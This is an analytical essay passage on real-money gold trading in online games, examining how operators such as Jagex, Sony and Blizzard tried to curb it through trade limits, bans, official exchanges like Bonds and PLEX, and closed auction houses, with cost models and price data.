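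The strongest reply to Koster came from a commenter, Makaze, who didn't like Tobold's restrictions either. Makaze argued that the aim was to make real-money trading unprofitable on a large commercial scale. Koster's workarounds were mostly theoretical, in Makaze's view, because gold buyers expect an online shopping cart and prompt customer service, and few would put up with hired healers or chains of disguised auctions.

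Koster replied that Tobold had said "eradicate", and that the trade is viable because of the size of a game's audience. He also repeated his point about Asian games without transferable currencies. But levelling characters differs from selling gold, because a farm can stockpile gold and deliver it in minutes, whereas it has to level each customer's character separately after the order comes in. Edery's source put an hour of World of Warcraft play at less than 75 cents. Makaze seems right that blocking the easy route matters, even if people find others.

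### When a sale is worth making

Farmer had already noted that an outside sale requires the goods to be worth more than the cost of the transaction. Adding the cost of producing them gives a simple condition for a black-market sale:

buyer's valuation > production cost + handling cost + expected loss from bans

The buyer's valuation is the most they would pay, allowing for inconvenience and the chance of being cheated or punished. Production cost covers wages, computers and game subscriptions. Handling cost covers advertising, payment, customer service and delivery. The expected loss from bans is the probability that an order leads to a ban, multiplied by the value of the gold and accounts the seller would then lose. If the buyer's valuation exceeds the sum of the two costs and the expected loss, there is some price at which both sides gain.

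In this invented example, a customer would pay up to $20 for 1,000 gold. The gold costs the seller $6 to produce and $4 to handle. One order in 20 leads to a ban that costs the seller $40, so the expected loss is $2 per order. The seller needs at least $12 to cover these costs, and any price between $12 and $20 suits both sides.

| Countermeasure (invented figures) | Buyer's valuation | Production | Handling | Expected ban loss | Seller's total cost | Sale possible? |
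|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 | $6 | $4 | $2 | $12 | Yes |
| Ban sellers twice as often | $20 | $6 | $4 | **$4** | $14 | Yes |
| Stop farming by bots | $20 | **$10** | $4 | $2 | $16 | Yes |
| Punish buyers | **$14** | $6 | $4 | $2 | $12 | Yes |
| All three of the above | **$14** | **$10** | $4 | **$4** | $18 | No |
| Limit one-sided trades, so that delivery takes 25 sales | $20 | $6 | **$13** | $2 | $21 | No |
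| Make gold less necessary in the game | **$8** | $6 | $4 | $2 | $12 | No |

To stop this sale by banning only sellers, the operator would have to raise the expected loss to $10 by catching one order in four instead of one in 20. More moderate measures can work together, although none would be enough alone.

Some buyers will also pay more than others. Someone willing to pay $30 would still buy under the limit on one-sided trades, at a price between $21 and $30. A countermeasure may drive away most customers without ending the trade, so Makaze and Koster can both be right. Brokers would also have fewer orders to cover their fixed costs, which could force out the large ones and leave a few small sellers.

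Actual margins seem to have been large. Boing Boing (2007) quoted Julian Dibbell's account of a Chinese gold farmer who earned about $1.25 for every 100 gold coins. His boss sold them to an online retailer for $3 or more, and the final customer paid as much as $20. At that price, the retailer had up to $17 to cover handling, losses and profit. The retailer could have absorbed the increase even if the operator had doubled the farm's costs and the farm had passed it all on.

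Bans also raise the price, which rewards the remaining sellers. In 2009 the operator of EVE Online banned hundreds of gold farmers and then a major trader. Heeks found that the game's currency rose by 72% against the dollar over the same period, though it still lost 83% of its value between June 2005 and November 2009. He concluded that enforcement had at most a temporary effect on prices, though the evidence was thin. Exchange rates in many games also jumped around the Chinese New Year, when gold farmers went on holiday, so a shortage of sellers could produce a similar rise without any bans.

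### Reducing the demand for gold

Koster wanted operators to make items less valuable to buyers. He proposed removing nearly all the statistics from equipment, so that a better sword would be a trophy or a tool, but players wouldn't need it to reach the next part of the game. Characters would get stronger by gaining levels instead. One of his readers asked how many of World of Warcraft's gold sellers would go out of business overnight if Blizzard gave away a flying skill that cost 5,000 gold.

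There is some evidence that this works. The black dye in Ultima Online had come from a programming fault. Koster said people mostly stopped selling it on eBay after the designers added it to the game officially. But scarcity is often what players enjoy. Tobold agreed that equipment without statistics would solve the problem, but thought it would end World of Warcraft's raids, in which large groups fight for rare equipment, and lose the game many of its subscribers. Looks alone can also support a market. In Guild Wars, players paid 65,000 gold for armour that differed from a 6,500-gold set only in appearance.

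Any of these measures also affects players who have never bought gold. Readers told Tobold that his merchant would stop them from making cheap equipment for guild mates. One remembered being a low-level healer in a huge battle and receiving some gold from a stranger in thanks. Tobold acknowledged several such downsides, but said that operators were avoiding a policy choice by pretending they didn't have one. Some of his readers suspected that operators had a financial motive, since a banned gold farmer buys a new account while a banned customer may leave for good, but they offered no figures. Jagex, which runs RuneScape, had already made the choice Tobold wanted. It was limiting how unequal a trade could be, and legitimate players were furious.

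## Has any operator managed to seal a game economy?

The best-documented attempt was in RuneScape, a browser-based fantasy game run by the British company Jagex, which at first relied on bans. *Bots and Real-World Trading Update*, an undated notice apparently from before Jagex changed its policy, reports that in about a week the company closed 19,075 accounts for using bots (programs that play in a person's place) and 2,300 whose owners had bought gold. One of those buyers had spent more than 140 days of playing time on the account.

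Ward (2008) reported in *How cash can change online games* that Jagex removed more than 525 billion farmed coins from RuneScape during 2007, worth about $2.6 million ($5 per million coins). Andrew Gower, one of RuneScape's creators, wrote about a year later in Jagex's *Wilderness and Real-World Trading Q&A* that bots, gold selling and credit card fraud had been growing so fast that the game would not have survived without drastic action. In December 2007 Jagex therefore set out to block the delivery of gold.

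### The limit of December 2007

Jagex's *Trade and Drop Changes* set a new limit of 3,000 coins on the difference in value between the two sides of a trade, and no player could gain or lose more than that in 15 minutes. Players could swap an item worth 15,000 coins for one worth 17,000, but they could not swap a party hat, a rare and very expensive item, for a bucket. The limit applied to most new accounts immediately, because gold sellers were using them to replace the accounts they had lost. Other players only got warnings until January 2008, which gave them time to return borrowed goods and hand out Christmas presents.

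The software needed a price for every item to check whether a trade was balanced. It took these prices from the Grand Exchange, a central marketplace in the game. Jagex's *The Grand Exchange* explains that players there could generally buy and sell only within 5% of an official market price, which moved as they traded. Koster had argued that software could not value goods as players do. Jagex's software instead held everyone to the official price.

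Jagex also tried to stop covert transfers, which move value by a route not designed for trade. It had already changed the shops, the party room and the duel arena, where a gold seller could deliver an order by losing a bet on purpose. Now it hid dropped items worth 3,000 coins or more from other players. Characters who died left a gravestone, and nobody else could take the goods under it. Jagex also stopped players from killing each other for loot in the Wilderness, a popular lawless region, because a seller could have carried gold there and let the customer win the fight.

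Jagex also tried to remove honest reasons for one-sided trades. For example, it gave extra bank space to players who had been storing goods with a friend, and it added a formal system for players to help others with their skills. The company predicted that the limit would stop gold sellers "dead", and said it had already researched every possible way around it.

Jagex relaxed the limit almost immediately. In January 2008, its *Unbalanced Trade Removal* gave paying members a larger allowance based on their quest points, earned by completing the game's adventures. The allowance was 3,000 coins for anyone with up to 50 points, then rose by 180 coins per point to 30,000 at 200 points. The lower of the two players' allowances applied to any trade between them. That September, Jagex's *Trade margin increase* (2008) raised the minimum to 5,000 coins, with a maximum of 10,000 for free players and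 60,000 for members. Jagex later gave long-term friends higher limits.

Quest points were a sensible choice because many honest players complete quests anyway, whereas a farmer has to spend hours on them and loses the benefit when Jagex closes the account.

### How much can pass through a limited channel?

A limit like this one narrows a channel without closing it. The value of the gold that sellers can deliver in a day is at most:

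limit per period × periods per day × number of accounts × outside price

An account limited to 3,000 coins every 15 minutes could pass on 288,000 coins a day (3,000 × 96). At the November 2009 price Heeks recorded, $4.50 per million coins, these were worth about $1.30, while a Chinese gold farmer earned around $5 a day.

| Limit per 15 minutes | Who had it | Coins per account per day | Value at $4.50 per million | Shortest time to deliver 1 million coins to one customer |
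|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | The original limit | 288,000 | $1.30 | 83 hours |
| 10,000 | Free players who had finished the free quests, from September 2008 | 960,000 | $4.32 | 25 hours |
| 30,000 | Members with 200 quest points, from January 2008 | 2,880,000 | $12.96 | 8 hours |
| 60,000 | Members with 270 quest points, from September 2008 | 5,760,000 | $25.92 | 4 hours |

These figures assume a trade every 15 minutes, day and night. Under the original limit, a customer playing two hours a day could receive about 24,000 coins a day, so a million would take six weeks. The seller would have to meet the customer 334 times to fill a $4.50 order. Handling would cost more than almost any buyer would pay, so the condition for a black-market sale would rarely be met.

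Most such limits are weak when accounts are free, because a farm can open a thousand of them and send a thousand times as much gold. Jagex's limit was less vulnerable because it applied to gains as well as losses. However many accounts the farm had, a customer's character could take in only 3,000 coins every 15 minutes. The formula should therefore use the number of sending accounts or the number of receiving accounts, whichever is smaller, assuming they all have the same limit. A farm could still grow by finding more customers, but each of them would have to wait just as long.

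The September 2008 limits were much looser for experienced players. A farm with a well-developed member's account could deliver a million coins to a similarly experienced customer in an afternoon. Jagex said the looser limits would not increase the threat of real-money trading. That is plausible for sales to beginners, whose own low limits still applied, but less so for sales between experienced players.

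### What got through

Most of the direct evidence of how well the limit worked comes from Jagex, which was defending an unpopular decision. Its chief executive, Geoff Iddison, told Ward in February 2008 that complaints about farmers were well down and many bot accounts had disappeared. Gower later said that real-money trading was "MASSIVELY reduced" and that bots, trading and card fraud were at some of the lowest levels he had ever seen, though some trading remained and probably always would. Neither gave a count. A little support comes from a player who replied in the forum thread *gamasutra interview with jagex ceo iddison* (Stragomagus, 2008) that they were enjoying not seeing ten bots near every yew tree.

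Heeks provides the best independent evidence that a market survived. The dollar price of RuneScape coins did not fall between October 2007 and June 2008, though it fell later. Sites listed a price of $4.50 in November 2009, close to the $5 implied by Jagex's figures for 2007. Much harder delivery would tend to raise the price, but customers are also less willing to pay when delivery takes weeks, so a steady price could hide a large fall in sales. Heeks also averaged prices from websites, which could keep advertising gold they had trouble delivering. The prices therefore show that people were still offering RuneScape coins for dollars, but give almost no indication of how many they sold.

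The in-game price of Heeks's basket of RuneScape goods fell until late 2007 and then rose until late 2009. Fewer bots gathering raw materials could explain the rise, but Jagex was changing so much else in the game that the limit may not have been the cause.

Despite Jagex's claim to have researched every route, players found ways around the limit. The best known was junk trading. Suppose a party hat has an official price of 100 million coins, but its owner wants 120 million. The buyer hands over 120 million, and the owner adds a pile of unfinished bows and cheap seeds that hardly anyone wants but that have an official price of 20 million. The trade then counts as balanced. RSBandB Informer's *Junk Trading and the Economy* (2010) described a community of mainly high-level players who traded rare items this way and also rented them out, with the junk making up the fee.

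Gower was happy about junk trading and said that it did not allow real-money trading, which seems a little too strong. A player with a lot of junk could have traded it to a gold seller for coins and paid the seller in dollars outside the game. But the junk's official price would have had to be as high as the number of coins. Buying junk at that price would have defeated the purpose, and a poor beginner would not have had much of it already. Junk trading therefore probably opened the economy mostly to players who were already rich. When a player mentioned that people were also using Bounty Hunter, one of the new combat games, to transfer money, Gower promised to adjust it further.

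Bots survived too, according to Jagex. In February 2010 the company sued two brothers in Florida who sold a program that played RuneScape automatically. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts (2010) summarised Jagex's allegations that more and more players were using bots and that honest players were becoming frustrated and leaving. This is hard to reconcile with Gower's account of a huge success. Jagex had an incentive to exaggerate in both cases, and in the lawsuit it was seeking an urgent order against the program. Ten Ton Hammer's *runescape bot lawsuit suffers a setback* reported that the court refused the order and was not convinced that Jagex would suffer irreparable harm.

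Both accounts could still be true. The brothers' customers could use the program to develop their own characters, which doesn't require transferring gold. A trade limit makes a bot much less useful to a gold farm, but it doesn't stop a player from using one to gain levels while asleep.

### What the limit cost

In *A Word About Our Updates*, written that December, Jagex admitted that the change would be tough for law-abiding players and said the company would "certainly not be gaining money or members". Players protested in the game. Two months later, in a post reprinted in RuneHQ's *The State of Play* (2008), Jagex conceded that it had fallen "some way short" of making everyone happy.

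Some of the loss was social. Players could give friends small presents but not large ones, and could no longer make a living by haggling. Jagex created a lending system so that friends could share equipment again. Its *Item Lending Update* reports that within a couple of weeks many players were using the system to rent out valuables for profit. Jagex then let them do so safely through the trade screen.

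The change also created work for Jagex's programmers. Gower said a huge share of the company's development effort over the following year had gone into new forms of combat between players, to replace what they had lost in the Wilderness. He said he would make the same decision again, but wished one of the replacements had been ready first.

The business does not seem to have suffered much. According to GamesIndustry.biz's *MMO Week*, Iddison said in 2008 that RuneScape was helping the company grow by around 35% a year. His October 2008 count of more than a million subscribers, and rising, is more informative, because part of the earlier growth must have come before the limit. With free trade, the game might have grown faster or, if Gower was right about the fraud, collapsed.

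### The vote and the return of free trade

In late 2010 Jagex's new chief executive, Mark Gerhard, asked players whether they wanted free trade and the old Wilderness back. In *Wilderness and Free Trade Vote*, he warned that restoring them would make cheating "a bigger issue than it is today". His warning is more convincing than the company's earlier praise for the trade limit, because he was offering to abolish it.

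Jagex started with a petition, which collected 1.2 million names in less than a day. According to the RuneScape Wiki, people could enter any account name without a password and had no way to vote against. The referendum that followed required players to log in and let them choose yes, no or no preference. By 14 January 2011 it had drawn 1,234,658 votes, with 91% in favour and 7% against.

The referendum was not a representative poll. Anyone with several accounts could vote several times, including gold farmers. Players who wanted only the Wilderness or only free trade had to accept or reject both. The turnout was also small: around 2009, MCV's *Jagex's Mark Gerhard* reported 8.5 million active accounts. Still, more than a million votes favored reversal even though voters had been told that cheating would get worse, which shows that the limit had made the game worse for many players.

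Free trade returned on 1 February 2011. Mark Ogilvie, the game's lead designer, told Massively (2011) that Jagex could now shut gold-selling websites and find the accounts holding the gold much faster. It could also take the gold away from cheats instead of just banning them. He did not want to have to remove the features again.

The new methods did not hold back the bots for long. In October 2011, Jagex's *Update on our ongoing battle against bots* described the problem as "still huge" and said the war was not going in the company's favour. Later that month Jagex deployed a new technical measure that, according to Engadget's *RuneScape* (2012), banned about 1.35 million free accounts and 150,000 paying ones in a single day, at a cost of $750,000 a month in lost subscriptions. Server activity fell by 60%.

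If the bans caused most of that fall, bots had accounted for more than half of the activity in the game. This is the strongest evidence that the limit had worked, because the problem became so severe within nine months of its removal. It isn't conclusive, since there is no similar figure for 2010 and Jagex had just become better at detecting bots. But the company had predicted that free trade would bring more bots.

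In November 2011 Jagex again limited how much players could give away, this time only on new free accounts. Gerhard announced in *Anti-Gold-Farming Measures* that such an account could give away at most 25,000 coins per day, including through dropped items, until its owner paid for membership. Gerhard expected this to make disposable accounts 100 times less effective for gold farming.

The daily allowance was less than a tenth of the 288,000 coins a day that the original limit allowed, but the new rule was easier to get around because it did not restrict what players could receive. Forty new accounts could give a customer a million coins within minutes. At Heeks's 2009 price, each account could deliver about 11 cents' worth of gold a day, so the limit would work only if opening and running an account cost more than that. Jagex had just raised that cost by requiring a valid email address.

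A farmer could also remove the limit permanently by subscribing once. Membership cost $5 a month in 2008, which would buy about 1.1 million coins at the 2009 price, so a subscription was worth buying for any bot that could earn more than that before Jagex caught it. Free accounts that already existed were also exempt.

Jagex never restored the general limit. In 2013 it launched Old School RuneScape, a separate version of the game based on a backup from August 2007, a few months before it introduced the restrictions. Jagex's *Protecting Game Integrity* (2017) reports that the company banned 237,923 bots from this version in one month, and that players were using duels for real-money trading again. By then Jagex was also selling Bonds, an approved way of turning real money into game money.

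### Bound items, games without trade and Ironman accounts

An operator can go further than Jagex did in 2007 and ban some transfers entirely. In World of Warcraft, many of the best rewards are bound to the character that earns them, so the player cannot sell them or give them away. A farmer cannot get around this by opening more accounts, because no account can transfer a bound item.

The buyer can get the whole character instead. Police Professional's *Virtual worlds, real money* attributes the market in World of Warcraft accounts to these bound rewards. The highest price it notes for an account is £5,000, in September 2007. According to *Challenges of Securing Massively Multiplayer Online Games* (2023), sellers customarily build up a valuable account and then offer it on a site such as eBay or Craigslist.

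People buy accounts for reasons besides binding. A reader's comment on Koster's *SOE whitepaper on Station Exchange* (2007) cites a price of up to $2,000 for an EverQuest II character on Sony's official exchange, where people could buy items and money separately. A developed character saves its buyer months of play, whether or not its equipment is transferable. An account sale in a game with bound items therefore doesn't necessarily replace a gold sale that the operator prevented.

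RuneScape accounts were also worth stealing while the trade limit was in force. *MMORPG criminal gets nicked in real world* (Barak, 2009) quotes Gerhard on a police case over hijacked accounts. With free trade, a thief can quickly strip an account of its gold and items. The limit would have slowed this, which makes it more likely that thieves wanted the accounts themselves, though some may have settled for junk trades or whatever the limit allowed.

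Selling accounts for real money is less convenient than selling gold. Gold is identical for every buyer and can be sold in any amount, but every account is different and takes a long time to produce. A buyer who wants one sword has to pay for a whole character, and the original owner may later persuade the operator to return the account to them. EverQuest accounts also sold for less than their contents were worth. Forcing buyers to purchase accounts instead of gold should therefore reduce the trade, especially among people who only want to spend a few dollars.

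The extreme case is a game with no trade between players. Sellers could not deliver gold, and the operator would not need a system to tell gifts from sales. Services such as levelling would remain for sale, as Koster and Zheng observed, but most of the economy would be gone. Players might still produce goods and buy from computer-controlled shopkeepers, but they would have no reason to specialise, and there would be no market prices to observe.

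In 2014 Jagex offered such a closed economy to players who wanted it, by introducing Ironman accounts. These accounts share the world with ordinary ones, but they cannot trade with other players and have to gather or make almost everything themselves. Their owners choose a stricter version of the restrictions that caused protests in 2007, and many are proud of it, because their equipment shows what they have achieved without trading or gifts.

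RuneScape's Ironman accounts cannot receive coins from other players, so their owners have no use for a gold seller. But an owner can still pay someone else to play the account, or sell it. Either would defeat the purpose of the Ironman title, yet the game's records would still show a character that had never traded. Ironman accounts protect one group's achievements from purchased goods, but they do not seal the game's economy, because everyone else can still buy gold.

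### Economies that nobody studies

The cases in this literature overrepresent closed economies that leaked. Journalists and economists have little to write about when a game stays closed, but a leak produces gold sellers, angry players, lawsuits and a dollar price. Heeks's comparison of exchange rates, for instance, used prices collected from gold traders, so it could not have included any game that had kept its gold off the market.

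The resulting error could be large. Suppose that 30 out of 100 closed economies leak badly, and that researchers study 80% of those but only 10% of the other 70. Their sample would contain 24 leaky economies and 7 others, so they would find serious leaks in 77% of it when the true figure was 30%. Nobody knows the real percentages, so we can't infer much about how often closed economies leak in general from the fact that most of the famous games leaked.

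There is also a bias in the other direction, since some economies may look closed only because nobody has searched for their black markets.

A game economy may stay closed even if its seal is weak. If the game has few players, or its money buys nothing they badly want, no one will bother to set up a website to sell that money. Its operator could have the same rules as Ultima Online and still see no leaks. The most useful cases are economies whose money people were already buying before the operator tried to stop them. RuneScape is one of these, and it is even more useful because Jagex later removed the limit.

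One could get a better estimate by listing all the online games launched in a given period, recording which transfers each one allowed, and counting the offers of gold, accounts and services per thousand players. The list would have to include games that had failed and games with no offers found. One could then compare games of similar size to see whether those with tighter limits had less outside trade.

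## Does an official exchange end the black market?

An operator that cannot stop players from buying gold can offer an official exchange, an approved way to turn real money into game money. The operator hopes that players will then stop buying from gold farmers. Jagex tried this in September 2013, less than three years after it lifted RuneScape's trade limits.

### How a Bond works

Jagex's *An Important Message from Mod MMG* (2013) introduced a new item called a Bond. A player could buy one on the company's website for $5 and sell it to another player for as much gold as the two agreed on, in person or through the Grand Exchange. The second player could redeem the Bond for 14 days of membership or a few other extras that normally cost real money.

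This exchange only moves existing gold from one player to another, whereas a gold farm adds to the supply. Bonds can also remove gold, because a Bond becomes untradeable after its first trade and anyone who wants to resell it must pay a tax of 10% of its Grand Exchange value.

Jagex fixed the price of a Bond in dollars and let players settle its price in gold. The exchange rate follows from the two:

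price of 1 million gold = price of a Bond in dollars ÷ price of a Bond in millions of gold

If a $5 Bond sells for 10 million gold (an invented figure), a million gold costs 50 cents. When more people want gold, they offer more Bonds, the price of a Bond in gold falls, and a million gold costs more dollars.

A player who trades gold for a Bond never receives dollars. In the ECB's terms, Bonds turned RuneScape's gold from a closed currency into a one-way currency. A gold farmer cannot pay rent or wages in memberships, and even an honest player can use only a limited number of them. Bonds therefore gave the farms' customers another way to buy gold, but gave the farms no legal way to earn cash.

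EVE Online's PLEX, which is older than the Bond, works the same way. Players buy game time with money and resell it for game currency. Blizzard followed with the WoW Token in 2015. According to PC Gamer's *WoW Classic players furious at addition of controversial item*, a Token gives 30 days of game time or can be sold in the auction house for gold. *Understanding Currencies in Video Games* (2022) cites a black-market price of about $20 for 15,000 to 20,000 gold from the years when World of Warcraft's currency was closed "in theory". It classes the currency as one-way since the Token was introduced.

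### Did Bonds deal a "death blow"?

Mark Gerhard, Jagex's chief executive, hoped that Bonds would "deal a death blow to the long-standing issues with gold farming". He argued that real players would now meet the demand for gold, so farmers could no longer exploit it. A Bond reduces what a buyer will pay a farmer, since nobody needs to pay more than the official price, but it doesn't raise the farmer's costs.

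MCV's *Jagex chokes RuneScape gold farmers with Bonds system* later reported that the wealth generated by gold farming had fallen by over 80%. Jagex's chief operating officer called the impact "strong and immediate". The article doesn't explain how the fall was measured, and Jagex was improving its bot detection at the same time. In Jagex's *Mod MMG on Myths and Misconceptions*, Gerhard credited both Bonds and the detection system, BotWatch, with keeping suspicious activity at "rock bottom" in the main game. A large fall is believable, but it is hard to say how much of it Bonds caused.

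Old School RuneScape is a second case. It had no Bonds of its own until 2015, but Bonds from the main game were already affecting it. Jagex said in *Permanent F2P Discussion* (2015) that 25% of Old School players had used Bonds through "swapping clans", groups that exchanged gold in one game for gold in the other. A player could buy a Bond in the main game, sell it there for gold, and swap that gold for Old School gold. The official exchange in one economy had thus partly opened a neighbouring one. Swaps between versions of World of Warcraft, which Blizzard now prohibits, can have a similar effect.

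Jagex expected Bonds to reduce bots and real-money trading in Old School RuneScape, and it expected the swapping clans to disappear. But it warned that Bonds would not solve the bot problem on their own, especially because it planned to let people play for free. Jagex also wanted to retain paying members, and it projected that the game would have more players after five years with Bonds than without them.

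Bots remained a huge problem in Old School. The 237,923 bans in one month of 2017 came more than two years after Bonds arrived. PC Gamer's *Old School RuneScape players revolt* gives a figure of 7 million bans for a later year in its headline, and reports that around 900 billion gold was leaving the economy each week as Jagex removed bots. Jagex's *Player Support* (2025) reports 4.29 million bans in Old School that year but only 135,000 in the main game. Both games had Bonds, so Bonds cannot explain the difference.

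Ban counts are a poor measure of how many bots are active at once, because a farm may replace a banned account within hours and better detection raises the count. Prices offer some independent evidence. Notebookcheck's *Old School RuneScape finally feels fair again* (2026) reports that Jagex had banned over 6.2 million accounts by early June 2026, and that items that bots used to gather in bulk had become 40–90% more expensive. Places once crowded with bots were empty, though some farmers were apparently holding accounts in reserve. If the bot farms have been decisively beaten, it was bans that beat them, eleven years after Old School got its official exchange.

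### Two prices for the same gold

The best data on how the legal and illegal markets coexist come from Old School RuneScape. *Market Interventions in a Large-Scale Virtual Economy* (Hogan-Hennessy, Xenopoulos and Silva, 2022) uses daily prices and trading volumes for roughly 4,000 items on the Grand Exchange from August 2021 to August 2022. The data came from RuneLite, a program that about 75% of players used to run the game.

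The paper examines the effects of two measures that Jagex introduced in December 2021. The first was a 1% tax on Grand Exchange sales, which the seller pays. Items that sell for 100 gold or less are exempt, and the tax is capped at 5 million gold per item. The second was an item sink, in which Jagex uses the tax to buy certain high-level items from players and delete them. The sink covered 34 items from 9 December and 27 more a week later.

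To isolate the effect of the tax, Hogan-Hennessy and colleagues compared items priced just below and just above 100 gold and found no detectable difference in trading volume. At 500 million gold, where the cap takes effect, they estimated that the tax reduced volume by 6.9% (95% confidence interval 1% to 13%). For the item sink, they compared the targeted items with a control group of expensive items whose prices had not moved with theirs. The sink raised prices by about 7% in the first group and 14% in the second, with no detectable change in volume.

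The tax also affected gold farms, because they typically use the Grand Exchange to sell what their bots gather. To see whether this changed the black market, Hogan-Hennessy and colleagues recorded the prices that illicit sellers charged for gold. A million gold cost about $0.495 on average, and statistical tests showed no significant break in the mean or variance of this price after the intervention. The official price for the same amount, calculated from Bonds at $6.99 each, averaged $4.17 and ranged from $2.50 to $6.50.

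The lack of a break is weak evidence that a black market can withstand intervention. A 1% tax on $0.495 is half a cent, while the sellers' prices ranged from 45 to 58 cents, so farms could have passed on the entire tax without anybody noticing. The study also had no data on how much gold the sellers sold. It started six years after Bonds reached Old School, so it could not compare the black market before and after the official exchange opened.

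It does show that the exchange had not ended the trade. Strangers could still buy gold at a stable rate that varied little between sellers, even though they had a legal alternative.

Black-market gold was also far cheaper:

1 − ($0.495 ÷ $4.17) = 0.88, a discount of about 88%

Some of the paper's figures conflict, however. It lists seven illicit sellers in one place and ten in another, but this makes little difference because both sets of prices are close to 50 cents. The discrepancy in the official price matters more. Hogan-Hennessy and colleagues valued the 4.5 trillion gold's worth of goods that players traded each day at $1.45 per million gold, which they described as roughly the price implied by a Bond. This is well below the $2.50 minimum in their own official series.

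At $4.17 per million, a $6.99 Bond would have cost 1.7 million gold, and at $1.45, 4.8 million. In a blog post from about 2018, a player put the price of an *Old School RuneScape* Bond at 4.3 to 4.5 million gold. The post is a few years older than these figures, but it makes $1.45 look more plausible. The $4.17 figure may come from an official series that records the price of a Bond in millions of gold. A mean of 4.17 million gold per Bond would imply $1.68 per million, which is reasonably close to $1.45. With $1.45 as the official price, the black-market discount is 66%.

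### Why buyers use both

Buyers of the cheaper gold risk being scammed or banned. The table shows what the two candidate prices would mean for a buyer who wants 10 million gold and values their account at $500.

| | Official price $4.17 per million | Official price $1.45 per million |
|---|---|---|
| Gold needed to buy a $6.99 Bond | 1.7 million | 4.8 million |
| Black-market discount | 88% | 66% |
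| Saving on 10 million gold | $36.75 | $9.55 |
| Chance of losing the account that would cancel the saving | 7.4% | 1.9% |
| Value of one Bond's gold at the black-market price | $0.83 | $2.39 |

At an official price of $1.45, this buyer is better off using Bonds if an illicit purchase carries more than about a 2% chance of losing the account. Somebody with a new account worth $20 could accept a risk of nearly 50%. Players who have spent years on a character therefore have good reason to pay the official price, but the discount can still be worth the risk for those with little to lose. The calculation leaves out the risk that a seller never delivers and some buyers' reluctance to cheat, both of which favour Bonds.

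It also suggests why punishing buyers can complement an official exchange. Before Bonds, a player who feared a ban had to go without gold. Now they can pay more and buy it legally. After some 20 years of pursuing sellers, Jagex announced that it would act against buyers too, because they "fuel demand". Blizzard was doing the same in October 2026, when *Engaging in RMT is not worth putting your account at risk* (Williams and Whitelock, 2026) reported the company's warning that gold buyers in World of Warcraft: Forever could be permanently banned.

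The last row of the table concerns farms, which can use gold to pay for any membership their bots need. At the $1.45 price, a farm could spend gold worth at most $2.39 on the black market to get membership for which an ordinary customer paid $6.99. The official exchange thus lowers a farm's costs but also limits the price it can charge.

Blizzard's WoW Token allowed scammers to run bots cheaply, according to Mein-MMO's *Blizzard changes the WoW Token*, so Blizzard now requires anyone who uses one to have recently paid for a subscription with real money. This raises the cost of a new bot account, but an established farm can presumably afford one payment.

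Blizzard expected less from an official exchange than Jagex did, and its view was more realistic. It added the Token to Wrath Classic, a re-release of an older version of the game, after long resisting the idea. Blizzard's *Thoughts on WoW Token in Wrath Classic* presents the Token as one of many tools for making gold selling less lucrative, so that fewer sellers enter the business and more leave it.

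Official gold has become cheaper in Old School since the study, although Bonds cost more. Jagex's *Membership and Bonds Price Change* set the price of a Bond at $9.99 from 10 March 2026, still for 14 days of membership. The Way of St Andrews' *OSRS bond prices collapse*, a promotional post for a gold seller, says that a Bond had recently fallen to around 11 million gold, which works out at about $0.91 per million. The post attributes the fall partly to fewer bots buying Bonds. The source is poor, but the explanation fits farms' incentive to pay for membership in gold.

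### Sony lets players cash out

Eight years earlier, Sony had gone further than Jagex. It had banned the sale of EverQuest goods in 2000, but in June 2005 it opened Station Exchange, an auction site where EverQuest II players could sell currency, items and characters to one another for dollars. Sony did not sell any goods itself, but it handled delivery, so buyers no longer had to trust a stranger to do it. According to a launch statement on WorthPlaying, Sony removed each listed item from the game world, held it on a secure server, and placed it in the buyer's account after the auction.

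The exchange operated on only two of the game's 22 servers, so players who disliked the trade could avoid it. An early report in Game Developer put the number of registered accounts at 4,200 out of 30,000 on those two servers. Sony Online Entertainment (2007) announced that the exchange handled $1.87 million of sales in its first year when it published Noah Robischon's white paper, *Station Exchange: Year One*. GameSpot's *Sony scores with Station Exchange* had reported more than $180,000 of sales in the first 30 days. Twelve months at that rate would have come to about $2.2 million, so legal trade did not keep growing.

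*Sony's Experience with Its RMT Site* (2007) reports that of nearly 40,000 transactions, 68% were for currency, 18% for items and 14% for characters. Most buyers paid a fixed price instead of bidding. The white paper describes a player who needs armour to defeat an enemy, buys the platinum for it on the exchange, and goes straight back to the quest. Two sellers each made over $37,000 in the year, a full-time income, though many more made between $200 and $500 a month.

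Sony's main gain was in customer service. Disputes over the sale of virtual goods had taken up 40% of customer service staff's time. Koster, who helped start the white paper while at Sony, quoted it as saying that total customer service time had since dropped by 30%. Birch (2007), in *economic report*, reported that disputes fell from 40% to 10%. The two figures are consistent if, for every 100 hours staff originally worked, the time spent on disputes fell from 40 hours to 10, which cut the total by 30 hours. Sony earned only $274,083 in commission and listing fees, which the white paper did not describe as a significant source of revenue.

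Castronova, commenting in Sony's press release, concluded that there was "just as much activity, but a lot less fraud". Birch reported that he was disappointed that real-money trading had not declined on the other servers. That claim is uncertain because, according to a reply on Koster's blog, Sony had found it difficult or impossible to determine how much gold farming took place on those servers. But a decline would have been surprising, because players on the other 20 servers could use the exchange only by moving to a different server. The black market therefore still had customers with no convenient alternative.

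The effects on play seem to have been small. Koster's summary mentions only slight differences in guild size and levelling speed between the exchange servers and the others, though players on the former had more cash. Even so, when GameBanshee asked Sony in its *SOE Station Exchange Interview* about extending the service to every server, Sony replied "Absolutely not". It had promised to keep the service separate, and for future games it was leaning towards allowing only sales of certain items that did not affect play.

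### Blizzard closes a legal market

Blizzard built two auction houses for Diablo III, a game about killing monsters to find better equipment. Players traded items for gold in one and, as bit-tech's *Blizzard to close Diablo III Auction House* (2013) explains, could sell them for real money in the other. Blizzard did not separate the two groups of players. In September 2013, the same month Jagex launched Bonds, it announced that it would close both auction houses.

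The production director, John Hight, said the auction houses were meant to provide "a convenient and secure system for trades". According to GameSpot's *Diablo III auction houses closing March 2014* (2013), he acknowledged that many players used them, but said they undermined the core of the game, which was to "kill monsters to get cool loot". PC Gamer's *Diablo 3 auction house closing in March 2014* (2013) reported that the game director, Josh Mosqueira, thought they had affected the integrity of the gameplay.

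These reasons have little to do with fraud or gold farmers. A player who can buy a better sword in the auction house within a minute has less reason to hunt for one, whether the sword costs gold or dollars. That is presumably why Blizzard closed the gold auction house as well. The effect was probably stronger in Diablo III than in EverQuest II because finding equipment made up so much of the game.

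### What an operator gains and gives up

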